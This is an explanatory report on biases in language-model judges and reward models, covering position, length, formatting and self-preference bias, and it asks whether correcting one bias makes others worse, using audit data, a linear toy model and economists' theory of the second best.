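# Whether removing one known judge bias makes the others worse

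## What biases do judges have, and how are they measured and removed?

In the evaluation of language models, a judge is a language model or a person that scores answers or picks the better of two. Developers need judges because open-ended tasks, such as writing a travel blog, have no answer key that a program could check against. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of language models as judges. In it, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human voters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the voters agreed with one another. Language-model judges now rank chatbots on leaderboards, grade medical answers and label data for training new models.

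Most judges work in one of two ways. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question with two answers and names the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it sees one answer and gives it a score. Pairwise comparison picks up subtle differences, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of models (eight models make 28 pairs). Single-answer grading needs fewer judgments, but its scores drift more when the judge changes. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey, *LLMs-as-Judges*, that the two methods can also disagree, since an answer that scores 5 may lose a direct comparison with one that scored 4.

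A reward model is trained on preferences to give an answer a numerical score. It is typically a language model modified to output a single number instead of text. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) gives the usual formula, called the Bradley-Terry model, for turning two scores into the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2. The probability is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores and σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Developers often use these scores to train another model to write answers that score well.

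Judges and reward models also respond to cues, which are features of an answer or its presentation, such as length or position, that can sway a judge independently of the answer's quality.

### The signed bias score

To measure a bias, researchers need pairs of answers that differ in one cue and are otherwise equally good. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) built an audit set, a fixed collection of such pairs for measuring a judge's biases. Each pair consists of an answer and either a padded version of it, an identical copy, or the same content in different formatting. The correct verdict is always a tie, so any consistent preference is bias.

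The signed bias score is the share of verdicts for the favoured cue minus the share against it, and it runs from −1 to +1. For example, if a judge compares 50 pairs of equally good answers and picks the longer answer 30 times, the shorter answer 10 times and declares 10 ties, its score is 30/50 − 10/50 = +0.40. A judge with an equally strong preference for shorter answers would score −0.40. With only 50 pairs, the 95% interval around +0.40 is wide, roughly +0.18 to +0.62. The score also can't distinguish a judge that always declares a tie from one that tosses a coin, because both score near zero.

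Researchers therefore use other measures beside it. One is the flip rate, the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the answers swap positions. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, send the same prompt twice to count how many verdicts change by chance, then subtract that number from the changes that follow a cue. Others put the cue on the worse answer and record how often the judge still picks the better one.

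### Position, length, formatting and self-preference

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. Suppose one answer is that 3.8 is larger than 3.11, and the other is that 3.11 is larger. A judge biased towards the first position picks whichever answer comes first, so it contradicts its own verdict when the two are swapped.

The order of the answers had a very large effect on verdicts in 2023. Zheng and colleagues gave three judges pairs of similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of them, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Anthropic's Claude-v1 on 24%. Those figures are now out of date. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. The gap ranged from 0.002 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model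 from Alibaba, and was below 0.05 for twelve of the judges. Lukassen and colleagues found that swapping the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for five language-model judges from 2026, compared with 37 and 21 for two judges from 2024.

Position bias was small in several tested judges, but it may be larger in other tests. Norman and colleagues measured only 0.041 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but on a benchmark of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 pairs on which the same model's verdict depended on the order. In 794 of them, it chose the second answer both times. The direction of the bias can also change. GPT-4o-mini leaned towards the first answer on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), but strongly towards the second in *BayesJudge*. The layout of the prompt may explain this. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*,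 Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) placed the source article before or after the two summaries. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. Model size also seems to matter. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports more severe position bias in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, and much less in models that reason at length before they answer.

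Length bias is favouring an answer for its length. Zheng and colleagues took answers that contained a list, had GPT-4 reword every item, and put the reworded list in front of the original, so that five items became ten with nothing added. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of 23 cases, GPT-4 in 2. Soumik's more recent scores, from tests run in 2025, show judges that differ even in direction:

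| Judge | Length bias | Formatting bias |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | −0.12 | +0.68 |

On position, none of the five exceeded 0.04, although that test used identical answers, which are easy to call a tie.

Other recent results on length differ. All five 2026 language-model judges tested by Lukassen and colleagues rated a better answer less favorably once it contained padding. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges (below 0.011). In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight current models ranked eight answers to doctors' questions, and an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places better. Unlike a raw correlation,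 this analysis compared answers to the same question under the same judge and accounted for which model had written each. Some of those 1.31 places may be deserved, since a longer medical answer can contain more information. Padding tests rule out that explanation, so their results and those from natural answers should not be read as estimates of the same quantity.

Formatting bias is favouring an answer for its markdown, the simple markup that produces headings, bullet points and bold type. A judge with this bias prefers a recipe set out under headings to the same recipe in plain sentences. In Soumik's tests it was the largest bias for four of the five judges. Readers might also find markdown easier to use, so Soumik showed 30 of the pairs to two people. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The gap is wide, although there were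 only two people and they agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance. Formatting has the most influence when the answers are close in quality, and it seldom leads a judge to choose a wrong answer. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) added equations and step headings to incorrect answers and left the correct ones plain, and three recent judges still picked the correct answer 91% to 98% of the time.

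Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to favour answers from its own model. For example, a model might rank its own answer third of eight when every other judge ranks it fourth. Ansari and colleagues measured this difference and found that it averaged 1.22 places. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by amounts from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The judges did not know who had written each answer, and telling them made the effect slightly smaller. Shared style or shared ideas of a good answer are therefore likelier causes than knowing who wrote it.

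Researchers disagree about how much of this is self-preference. A model that got a question wrong may also be a poor judge of answers to that question, so it may pick its own wrong answer without favoring it for being its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and counting only the extra votes that the judge's own version received. In reruns of four earlier studies, mostly on older models, the judge's uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average. Some of the 1.22 places could have the same cause, because outside judges may catch an error that a model overlooks in its own answer.

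Reward models share most of these biases. *BiasReducer* (2026) lists length and formatting among them, and *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that even state-of-the-art reward models are sensitive to the writing styles of particular models. Position bias is the exception, because a reward model typically scores each answer separately, so there is no order to affect the score.

### Ways of removing a bias

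The bias that a correction is meant to remove is the target bias. Corrections fall into seven families.

Swapping the order of the answers is the oldest and simplest way to remove position bias. Zheng and colleagues asked the judge twice, once with the answers in each order, and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. Otherwise they recorded a tie. If a judge returns probabilities, Lukassen and colleagues note that averaging the two runs removes position bias by construction, but this doubles the number of judge calls.

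Instructions and rubrics change what the judge reads. The prompt can name the bias and warn against it, ask the judge to review its first verdict for bias, or list the criteria that should count. Yin and colleagues tested warnings and self-review across seven biases, with some success. In the medical rankings, however, a rubric barely changed self-preference, which was 1.22 places with the rubric and 1.26 without it.

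Panels combine several judges by vote, average or debate, in the hope that their biases differ and cancel. This is least likely when the judges are similar. Even if no model grades its own answers, a panel may include a model closely related to the one that wrote them. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies this overlap. Debate does not guarantee independence either, and *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) gives an example of a debate whose verdict changed when the order of the answers was reversed.

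Retraining changes the judge or reward model itself, either by using new examples in which the biasing cue no longer predicts the preferred answer or by changing the training objective. A variant leaves the judge unchanged and trains a second model to detect biased verdicts and send them back for review.

Statistical adjustment corrects a judge's output without changing the judge. The analyst estimates how much of a score or win rate is associated with a cue that biases the judge, then subtracts that part. A well-known example is the length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often a model would win if the answers were equally long.

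Developers apply training penalties one step later, when they use the reward model to train another model. They deduct points for the cue, usually length, so that the new model gains nothing by padding its answers. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that existing corrections for reward models mainly target length.

Evaluators can also edit the answers before the judge sees them, for instance by enforcing a word limit or removing markdown. This removes the cue that biases the judge but doesn't change the judge's preference for it.

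### What "worse" can mean

Any of these corrections may change biases it did not target. Spillover is any such change, good or bad. Bias substitution is the harmful case in which the target bias shrinks while the effect of another irrelevant cue grows. The claim that "the others get worse" can mean four different things, each of which needs different evidence.

Correcting one bias may make the judge rely more on another cue. For example, after a correction for length, its measured bias toward formatting might rise from +0.20 to +0.40 on the same audit set. Researchers can establish this only by measuring the second bias before and after the correction.

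Removing one bias may let another cue decide more verdicts, even if that cue's weight stays the same. Suppose a judge gives two points to the longer answer and one point to the first, and sees no difference in quality. Length decides every pair until a word limit makes the answers equally long. Position then decides every pair, although it is still worth one point. An audit using pairs that differ only in position would give the same result before and after the limit. This may have happened with the summaries studied by Zarei and colleagues. The longer summary won 74% of decided pairs at first and 57% after the researchers enforced a length limit. Under the limit, swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge and the layout. But they measured the effect of order only after the limit was in place, so nobody knows whether it had grown, or by how much.

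Overcorrection can reverse the target bias or remove real information about quality along with it. In a reversal, a judge that used to favour long answers starts to favour short ones, and a change in its score from +0.30 to −0.30 is no improvement. Losing information is a serious danger when correcting for length because, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes, part of the link between length and reward reflects genuine informativeness. Soumik's judges preferred a complete answer to a version cut to about 40% of its length in 88% to 100% of cases, and they were right to do so. A correction that made them indifferent to length would remove this correct preference.

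Finally, overall accuracy may fall even if no bias grows. In a comparison of nine debiasing strategies, Soumik applied order-swapping to LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better and the other only looks appealing. Agreement with the human labels fell for all five judges, from 1.5 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 11.1 for GPT-4o. The rule recorded a tie whenever the two orders produced different verdicts, and a tie is always wrong on these pairs.

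## Why might removing one bias make another worse?

Whether a correction affects other biases depends on how the cues go together in the answers and on how the developer makes the correction. A small made-up judge is enough to work this out. It scores an answer by adding three terms:

S = Q + 0.5L + 0.3F

S is the score, Q the answer's quality, L its length and F its amount of markdown formatting. L and F are in standard units, so 0 is the average answer and 1 is one standard deviation above it. An answer one standard deviation longer than average therefore gets an extra half point for its length, regardless of quality. Long answers tend to have more formatting, so L and F have a correlation of 0.6. Q is independent of both.

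Nobody measured this model judge's numbers, so it isn't evidence of how real judges behave. It is useful because we can calculate every effect of a correction. *Reward Bias Substitution* analyses a linear judge of almost the same form and does not offer it as an empirical model either. The link between the two cues is realistic, though. The same paper notes that an answer's length limits how many headings or bullet points it can hold.

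### Weight, total association and bias variance

"Formatting bias" can mean two different numbers here. One is the weight of formatting, which is the difference in score between two answers of equal quality and length when one has one unit more formatting. That difference is 0.3 here, and a researcher can measure it with edited pairs in an audit set.

Another researcher might compare answers without holding length or formatting fixed. An answer with one more unit of formatting is then, on average, also 0.6 units longer, and the extra length adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 points. Formatting's total association with the score is therefore 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, twice its weight. For length, the total association is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.68.

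The bias variance, which is the variance of 0.5L + 0.3F, measures all the undeserved points together as one number. It would be zero for a judge that scored on quality alone. Here it is 0.5² + 0.3² + 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.52.

A developer who wants to remove the length bias could do so in at least three ways, with quite different results:

| Judge | Weight of length | Weight of formatting | Total association of length | Total association of formatting | Bias variance |
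|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Subtract 0.5L | 0 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Refit without L | 0 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Subtract 0.68L | −0.18 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

### Subtracting the length term

If the developer knows that length has a weight of 0.5, they can subtract 0.5L without making the formatting bias worse. This leaves Q + 0.3F, so formatting keeps its weight of 0.3. Its total association with the score falls from 0.6 to 0.3, because well-formatted answers no longer gain points for their extra length.

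*Reward Bias Substitution* proves a general version of this result. For any judge whose scores on a set of answers are approximated by the best-fitting weighted sum of cues, subtracting one cue's term does not by itself change the other cues' weights on those answers.

Removing one bias can appear to make another worse if a developer rescales the scores afterwards. Suppose quality has a variance of 1, and the correction reduces the variance of the scores from 1.52 to 1.09. Restoring the old spread means multiplying every score by about 1.18. This raises formatting's weight from 0.30 to 0.35, but it raises quality's weight by the same factor, so formatting counts for no more relative to quality than before. An audit that reports only score gaps would still record a larger formatting bias.

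Length also keeps a total association of 0.18 with the corrected score, because longer answers still have more formatting. This association comes from formatting bias. A developer who mistakes it for leftover length bias may subtract more for length and overcorrect.

### Refitting the judge without length

Retraining can have a different effect, for example if the developer trains a new judge on the old judge's scores but gives it no access to length. The new judge can use only quality and formatting, but the scores it learns from still include the points for length.

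Consider two training answers of equal quality that are one unit apart in formatting. On average, the better-formatted one has 0.3 extra points for its formatting and 0.3 for the length that usually comes with it. The new judge has no way to separate the two, so the best fit credits all 0.6 points to formatting:

new weight of formatting = 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6

Formatting's weight has doubled. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. When an analysis leaves out something that affects the outcome, it attributes the effect to whatever correlates with the missing variable. Formatting would keep its weight of 0.3 if the old scores contained no points for length, or if length and formatting were uncorrelated.

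This is bias substitution in the strict sense. The new judge's scores don't depend on length when formatting is equal, so the correction would pass a test with padded answers, but a test with reformatted answers would show that the formatting bias has grown. If the judge is a reward model and its scores go through the Bradley-Terry formula, one extra unit of formatting now gives an otherwise equal answer a 65% chance of winning, up from 57%. An audit of natural answers would miss this increase because the total association of formatting is 0.6 both before and after. Retraining also removes much less bias than subtraction does, leaving more than two-thirds of the original bias variance.

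The developer can avoid this by including length in the fit and deleting its term only afterwards. Formatting then gets its own weight of 0.3, and the result is the same as with subtraction. Training on answers in which length and formatting are no longer correlated would also work, as would collecting new labels from judges without a length bias.

With a negative correlation, the same mechanism reduces the formatting bias. If heavily formatted answers tended to be short, with a correlation of −0.6, the refitted weight on formatting would be 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, because the points that formatting used to earn would exactly offset the points that short answers used to lose.

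### Subtracting too much

Developers usually don't know the weight of length and have to estimate it. The simplest method is to plot scores against length and draw the best-fitting line. Its slope is the total association, 0.68, which includes 0.18 points that belong to formatting. Subtracting 0.68L leaves:

Q − 0.18L + 0.3F

The correlation between this score and length is exactly zero, so a developer who checks only that number will conclude that the correction worked. But it has overcorrected and reversed the length bias. When two answers are equally good and equally formatted, one that is a unit longer used to win by 0.5 points and now loses by 0.18.

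Length and score are uncorrelated because the judge penalizes long answers for their length and rewards them equally for their formatting. These biases cancel only if length and formatting are related as they were in the original answers. On plain-text answers, nothing would offset the length penalty, so length would again correlate with the score, but negatively.

The model so far assumes that length is unrelated to quality. If longer answers tend to be better, the error grows. Suppose each unit of length came with 0.2 points of quality on average. The raw slope would then be 0.88, and subtracting it would penalise length by 0.38 per unit among answers of equal quality and formatting.

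Even so, the overcorrected judge has the lowest bias variance in the table, 0.06 against 0.09 for exact subtraction, because its length penalty offsets some of the points that long answers still get for formatting. Its scores are therefore closer to quality on average, although it treats some pairs of answers less fairly.

### Biases that cancel

In the original judge, length and formatting pushed scores in the same direction, but they can also offset each other. Suppose the judge keeps its weights but scores a different set of answers, in which some models write long prose and others write short bulleted lists, so the correlation between length and formatting is −0.6. Long answers then gain points for length and lose them for formatting, so the two biases partly cancel.

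Let the target cue have weight a, the other cue weight b, and let r be their correlation. The bias variance is:

a² + b² + 2abr

Removing the target bias leaves a bias variance of b². When a is positive, this makes the judge worse whenever a + 2br is negative. With formatting as the target, a = 0.3, b = 0.5 and r = −0.6, so the correction raises the bias variance from 0.09 + 0.25 − 0.18 = 0.16 to 0.25. The correction removes the formatting bias as intended and leaves the weight of length unchanged, but the scores are now further from quality.

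For example, suppose one answer is one unit longer, and the other is one unit more formatted and 0.3 points better. The better answer wins at first because it gets 0.3 points for quality and 0.3 for formatting, while the longer answer gets 0.5 for length. Without the formatting bias, the better answer gets only 0.3 points and loses.

The effect depends on which bias the developer removes. Removing the length bias instead would leave a bias variance of 0.09, an improvement on 0.16, and removing both would leave zero. The smaller of two opposing biases is the riskier one to remove alone. If the two are about equal and have a strong negative correlation, removing either one alone increases the bias variance. With two weights of 0.5 and a correlation of −0.8, it rises from 0.10 to 0.25 whichever one is removed.

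*Reward Bias Substitution* works through a similar case, also with a correlation of −0.6. Removing an irrelevant cue with a weight of 0.5 raises the mean square of the reward by 0.75. Of that rise, 0.40 is harmless and occurs because the removed cue was also negatively correlated with quality and had been hiding some of it. The other 0.35 is bias that the removed cue had been cancelling.

Two biases can also partly cancel when a judge favours one cue and penalises another that tends to appear with it. In Soumik's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 strongly favoured markdown but slightly favoured shorter answers. If the longer answers it judges also contain more markdown, these two preferences partly offset each other. Soumik tested each cue separately, so the results don't show how much the biases cancel in practice.

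### The theory of the second best

Economists have studied this problem since 1956, when Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published their theory of the second best. They showed that if one market has a distortion that nobody can remove, correcting distortions in other markets may leave people worse off. Economists already knew that, under strict conditions, perfectly competitive markets would produce an efficient economy, meaning one in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. The theory shows that when a government can't make every market competitive, making as many competitive as it can isn't always best.

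A simple case comes from Lipsey, in *Generality Versus Context Specificity*. In an economy with only two markets, suppose that the price in one is stuck at 20% above cost. The government can restore efficiency by setting the other price 20% above cost as well, because the two prices are then in the right proportion. Seen alone, the second markup looks like a distortion, but removing it would make the economy less efficient. (With a third market in which price equals cost, no markup in the second can fully restore efficiency.)

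The theorem applies beyond markets, to any problem in which someone maximises a goal that depends on several variables, subject to a limit on which combinations are possible (Wiens, 2019, *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*). At the best point, each pair of variables must be in a certain balance. If one pair can't reach its balance, the best remaining option usually requires the other pairs to depart from theirs too. The exception is when the goal and the limit are separable, which means roughly that the effect of one variable does not depend on the others.

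The judge with cancelling biases has the same structure. Suppose the developer can't remove the length bias of 0.5. With a correlation of −0.6, the formatting weight that gives the lowest bias variance is 0.3, which the judge already had, so any change to it, including removing it, would increase the variance. The overcorrected judge is another second-best solution. If its formatting weight is stuck at 0.3 and the correlation is +0.6, the length weight that gives the lowest bias variance is −0.18, the same penalty that the raw slope produced. In both cases, the term 2abr makes the best value of one weight depend on the other. When the correlation is zero, the term disappears, the problem becomes separable, and reducing either bias always helps.

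The comparison has limits, though. Schwarz points out in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best* that the theorem is about ratios between quantities that trade off against one another, and does not establish that moving closer to an ideal is generally a mistake. If each good contributes separately and more of it is always better, the closest achievable state to the ideal is still plausibly the best one. The linear judge has no forced trade-off, since a developer could in principle set both weights to zero. It therefore fits the original theorem less well than it fits Lipsey's looser statement that following some of the ideal rules when others are out of reach will not necessarily improve the result.

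Economists have debated what to do when you don't know which way distortions, such as these biases, interact. Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1977 that policymakers should follow the ideal rule anyway. Lipsey replied that Ng's reasoning supports leaving things as they are, because a policymaker in a real economy, which already has many distortions, doesn't know whether the best setting is above or below the current one, and a wrong move does more harm than a right move of the same size does good.

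Ng's argument holds for the linear judge. Suppose the developer knows both weights but thinks correlations of +0.6 and −0.6 are equally likely. Removing the formatting bias lowers the bias variance from 0.52 to 0.25 if the correlation is +0.6 and raises it from 0.16 to 0.25 if it is −0.6. The variance falls by 0.09 on average, so removal is the better choice. Lipsey's reply doesn't apply because the best formatting weight is either 0.3 or −0.3, never above the current 0.3. The developer seldom has to guess the correlation anyway, because a short program can calculate it by counting words and headings in the answers.

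### Why a remaining cue can decide more close calls

Exact subtraction leaves the weight of formatting at 0.3, but formatting may decide more verdicts than before, as position did after the word limit in the earlier example. This could happen, for example, when the judge has to pick a winner between two equally good answers.

Before the correction, length and formatting together decide such pairs. If both cues follow a normal distribution, the better-formatted answer wins 81% of the time. It loses the other 19% because its rival is so much longer that length outweighs formatting. After the correction, only formatting affects the result, so the better-formatted answer wins every time.

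The increase is limited to pairs of nearly equal quality. Over all pairs, with quality again having a variance of 1, the better-formatted answer wins 66% of the time before the correction and 59% after it, because quality decides more verdicts once the length bias is removed. A benchmark that compares a strong model with a weak one would therefore benefit from the correction, while a leaderboard of nearly equal models could become more sensitive to formatting.

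Allowing ties can reverse the effect even for equally good answers. Suppose the judge declares a tie whenever the scores are within 0.2 points. After the correction, fewer undeserved points separate the answers, so ties rise from 16% to 36% of these pairs. The better-formatted answer then wins 64% of the pairs, down from 73%.

### When each mechanism does harm

Whether removing one bias makes another worse depends on both how the biases are correlated and how the correction is made. When length and formatting are positively correlated, refitting without length increases the weight of formatting, but subtracting the length term is safe. When they are negatively correlated, refitting can reduce the formatting bias, but exact subtraction may remove a bias that was cancelling another.

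The prediction is harder to apply to real judges, whose scores need not rise in a straight line with each cue. *Reward Bias Substitution* illustrates this with a reward that also depends on the square of one cue. The cue's estimated weight is +1.0 on answers with an average amount of it, but −1.4 on answers that average 1.5 standard deviations less. Subtracting a negative weight adds points, so a developer who used the second estimate to correct the score would strengthen the preference for that cue on ordinary answers. The linear model also doesn't predict how a language model will respond to an instruction to ignore length, which might change only the weight of length or other weights too. And if the developer uses the corrected score to train another model, that model will write different answers, in which the cues may have shifted.

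The table gives the conditions for a linear judge that favours both cues. As before, a is the weight of the target cue, b is the weight of the other cue, and r is the correlation between the cues. The entries for negative r in the first two rows assume that the correlation is weak enough that the other cue's total association does not fall below −b.

| Mechanism | Harm | No change | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
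| Subtracting the target's exact weight | If r is negative, the other cue's total association grows | The other cue's weight never changes | If r is positive, the other cue's total association shrinks |
| Refitting on the same labels without the target cue | If r is positive, the other cue's weight grows | r is zero, or the labels do not contain the target bias | If r is negative, the other cue's weight shrinks |
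| Subtracting the raw slope | If r is positive, the target bias reverses; if r is negative, part of it remains | r is zero, so the result equals exact subtraction | Bias variance falls on answers like those used to estimate the slope |
| Removing one of two cancelling biases | a is smaller than −2br | a equals −2br | a is larger than −2br, which is always true if r is zero or positive |
| Leaving close calls to the other cue | The judge must pick a winner between equally good answers | The two cues always favour the same answer | The judge can declare a tie, and the margin for ties is wide enough |

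## What happens to a language-model judge's other biases when one is corrected?

A developer can subtract one term exactly from the linear judge because its weights are known, but a language model has no such term. Developers instead correct it with prompts, extra calls or training, and they can learn how a correction affects its other biases only by experiment, measuring several biases before and after the same correction. Soumik found no earlier study that compared corrections and also measured their effects across biases.

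### Step-by-step reasoning and length

Between April and June 2025, Soumik ran five judges under nine strategies, including a plain-prompt baseline. The other eight included order-swapping, a rubric, a panel of different models and a majority vote over three calls to the same model. The strategies that matter most here are order-swapping, step-by-step reasoning and a combined strategy. In step-by-step reasoning, the judge must analyse both answers in writing before its verdict. The combined strategy uses this reasoning with order-swapping and a rubric that scores accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning.

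The audit set has 50 questions, ten each on mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual knowledge and instruction following. The short answers average 64 words and the padded ones 178. Soumik showed the judge each formatting pair in both orders, and also checked its overall accuracy on 400 MT-Bench comparisons with human verdicts and 200 adversarial pairs from LLMBar.

Step-by-step reasoning isn't aimed at formatting, but it reduced formatting bias from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meanwhile, length scores moved towards longer answers in four of the five judges:

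| Judge | Length bias at baseline | With step-by-step reasoning | With the combined strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

GPT-4o went from almost no length bias to a clear one. Claude's score also rose, by 0.18, but its bias shrank, from a slight preference for short answers to an even slighter preference for long ones.

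Most of these changes depend on very few verdicts. With 50 pairs, switching one verdict from the shorter answer to the longer one raises the score by 0.04, so two such switches would explain the whole change in Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o's rise of 0.30 needs at least eight changed verdicts and is the hardest to attribute to chance.

Even this rise is not a clear case of bias substitution, in which the target bias must shrink as another grows. GPT-4o's formatting bias started at only 0.10, so there was little to remove. In Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro, where formatting bias did fall, length bias did not grow in size. More likely, the new prompt itself changed how the judge treated length. Soumik suggests that judges given a more elaborate prompt may rate the longer answer as more thorough. The rubric in the combined strategy could add to this, since padding can look like completeness or depth.

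The combined strategy also shows why overall accuracy is a poor guide to individual biases. It raised agreement with the human verdicts on MT-Bench by 11.5 percentage points for Claude, 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4.5 for Llama, but all three judges also moved towards longer answers. A developer who checked only agreement would adopt the strategy without noticing the shift. If the human voters share the stronger preference for length, some of the gain could come from it, but the experiment can't isolate that effect.

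Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only judge whose length bias fell under the combined strategy. On 25 pairs in which the longer answer was complete and the shorter one was cut off, it chose the complete answer all 25 times at baseline but only 22 times under the combined strategy. Overcorrection would produce this pattern, but three errors are too few to establish it.

### Order-swapping and the cost of ties

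Order-swapping had little position bias to correct, because none of the five judges showed more than 0.04 on identical answers. It changed formatting bias by at most 0.06 and length bias by at most 0.16. Its main side effect was lower accuracy on LLMBar, which fell by at least 6.5 percentage points for three of the judges.

The tie rule can lower accuracy this much without any change in the judge's preferences. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs in which one answer is clearly better. It gives the same verdict in both orders on 80 of them and contradicts itself on the other 20. If the better answer is equally likely to come first or second, a single call gets about half of those 20 right. Under the tie rule, all 20 become ties and count as wrong, so the judge loses about 10 points. By the same arithmetic, GPT-4o's loss of 11.1 points corresponds to contradictory verdicts on about 22 pairs in 100.

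On MT-Bench, the same rule helps. Ties make up 24% of the human verdicts there, a far larger share than most of the judges gave at baseline. Order-swapping raised GPT-4o's share of ties from 4% to 21% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 4% to 13%. Agreement with humans rose by 2.0 points for GPT-4o and 4.7 for Flash, although only Flash's gain was clearly larger than chance. Whether order-swapping appears to improve a judge therefore depends partly on how many true ties the benchmark contains. If a judge returns probabilities, averaging them over the two orders avoids most of this problem, because the average still favours one answer.

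### How a scoring error reversed the length results

The first version of Soumik's study reported that all five judges preferred shorter answers, with scores from −0.20 for Llama to −0.76 for Claude. This result came from an error in the analysis, which counted every vote for the first slot as a vote for the longer answer. A model had written a base answer and an expanded version for each question, but in 16 of the 50 pairs the expanded version was shorter. The longer answer in those pairs was in the second slot, so the analysis counted their votes backwards.

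The two sets of scores fit this explanation closely. Moving 16 votes from one side to the other changes a score by 32/50, or 0.64. Gemini 2.5 Pro's baseline score rose from −0.24 to +0.40 after the correction, a change of 0.64, and the scores for Llama and Claude changed by the same amount. This would happen if all three judges had picked the longer answer in all 16 pairs.

The formatting test had a similar problem, because the markdown version always came first. With that order, all five judges scored between 0.76 and 0.92. Once Soumik added the same pairs in reverse order, the scores ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Position probably accounts for much of the difference. The judges had shown almost no position bias on identical answers, but those are a weak test of how position affects a choice between answers that look different.

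These errors also affected the conclusions about spillover. In the first version, order-swapping appeared to reduce formatting bias by 0.12 on average but increase length bias by 0.07. That analysis compared the sizes of the biases, and a length score with the wrong sign can make an improvement look like a deterioration. In the corrected results, the interactions are smaller and less consistent across judges.

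### A detector trained on four biases

Developers can leave the judge's prompt unchanged and add a second model that reviews its verdicts. *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such model, the Reasoning-based Bias Detector. The detector reads the question, the answers and the judge's verdict, writes an explanation and decides whether the verdict is biased. If it finds bias, the judge reads the explanation and decides again. This can repeat until the detector finds no more bias or the process reaches a fixed limit.

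The researchers trained the detector on four biases together: length, position, bandwagon and sentiment. For bandwagon bias, they added a false claim that 90% of people preferred the worse answer. For sentiment bias, they rewrote the correct answer in a gloomy tone and the wrong ones in a cheerful tone. They labelled a verdict as biased if the judge was right without the cue and wrong with it. A larger model then wrote explanations for the labels, and about 1,670 of these explanations became the training data.

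An 8-billion-parameter detector raised the average accuracy of eight judges by 37.2 percentage points on the length test, 9.9 on the bandwagon test and 8.5 on the sentiment test. Consistency between the two answer orders rose by 7.2 points. But the length test was extreme: correct answers were cut to a bare result averaging two tokens (short pieces of text), while wrong answers averaged 139. Because the training covered all four biases, we can't tell from these gains what happens to a bias left out of training.

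Yang and colleagues checked for one kind of overcorrection. If the correct answer is always short in training, a detector can learn to flag any verdict that favors a long answer, so they built a test in which the longer answer was always correct. A version of the detector trained only on yes-or-no labels scored zero. The version trained on explanations remained accurate, so it had learned more than a preference for short answers.

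They also put two cues in the same pair by adding a claim that most people preferred the longer, wrong answer. The accuracy of GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku fell sharply, and the detector then raised it by 45 and 63.8 points respectively. The detector can evidently handle two cues at once when it was trained on both and they favour the same answer.

### Unfamiliar biases

Yin and colleagues later tested the same 8-billion-parameter detector with three newer judges. The tests covered the four biases it was trained on and three new ones. For the new biases, the wrong answer had fabricated citations (authority), assertive wording (confidence) or professional formatting. They compared the detector with self-debiasing, in which the judge checks its first verdict for a named bias and then decides again.

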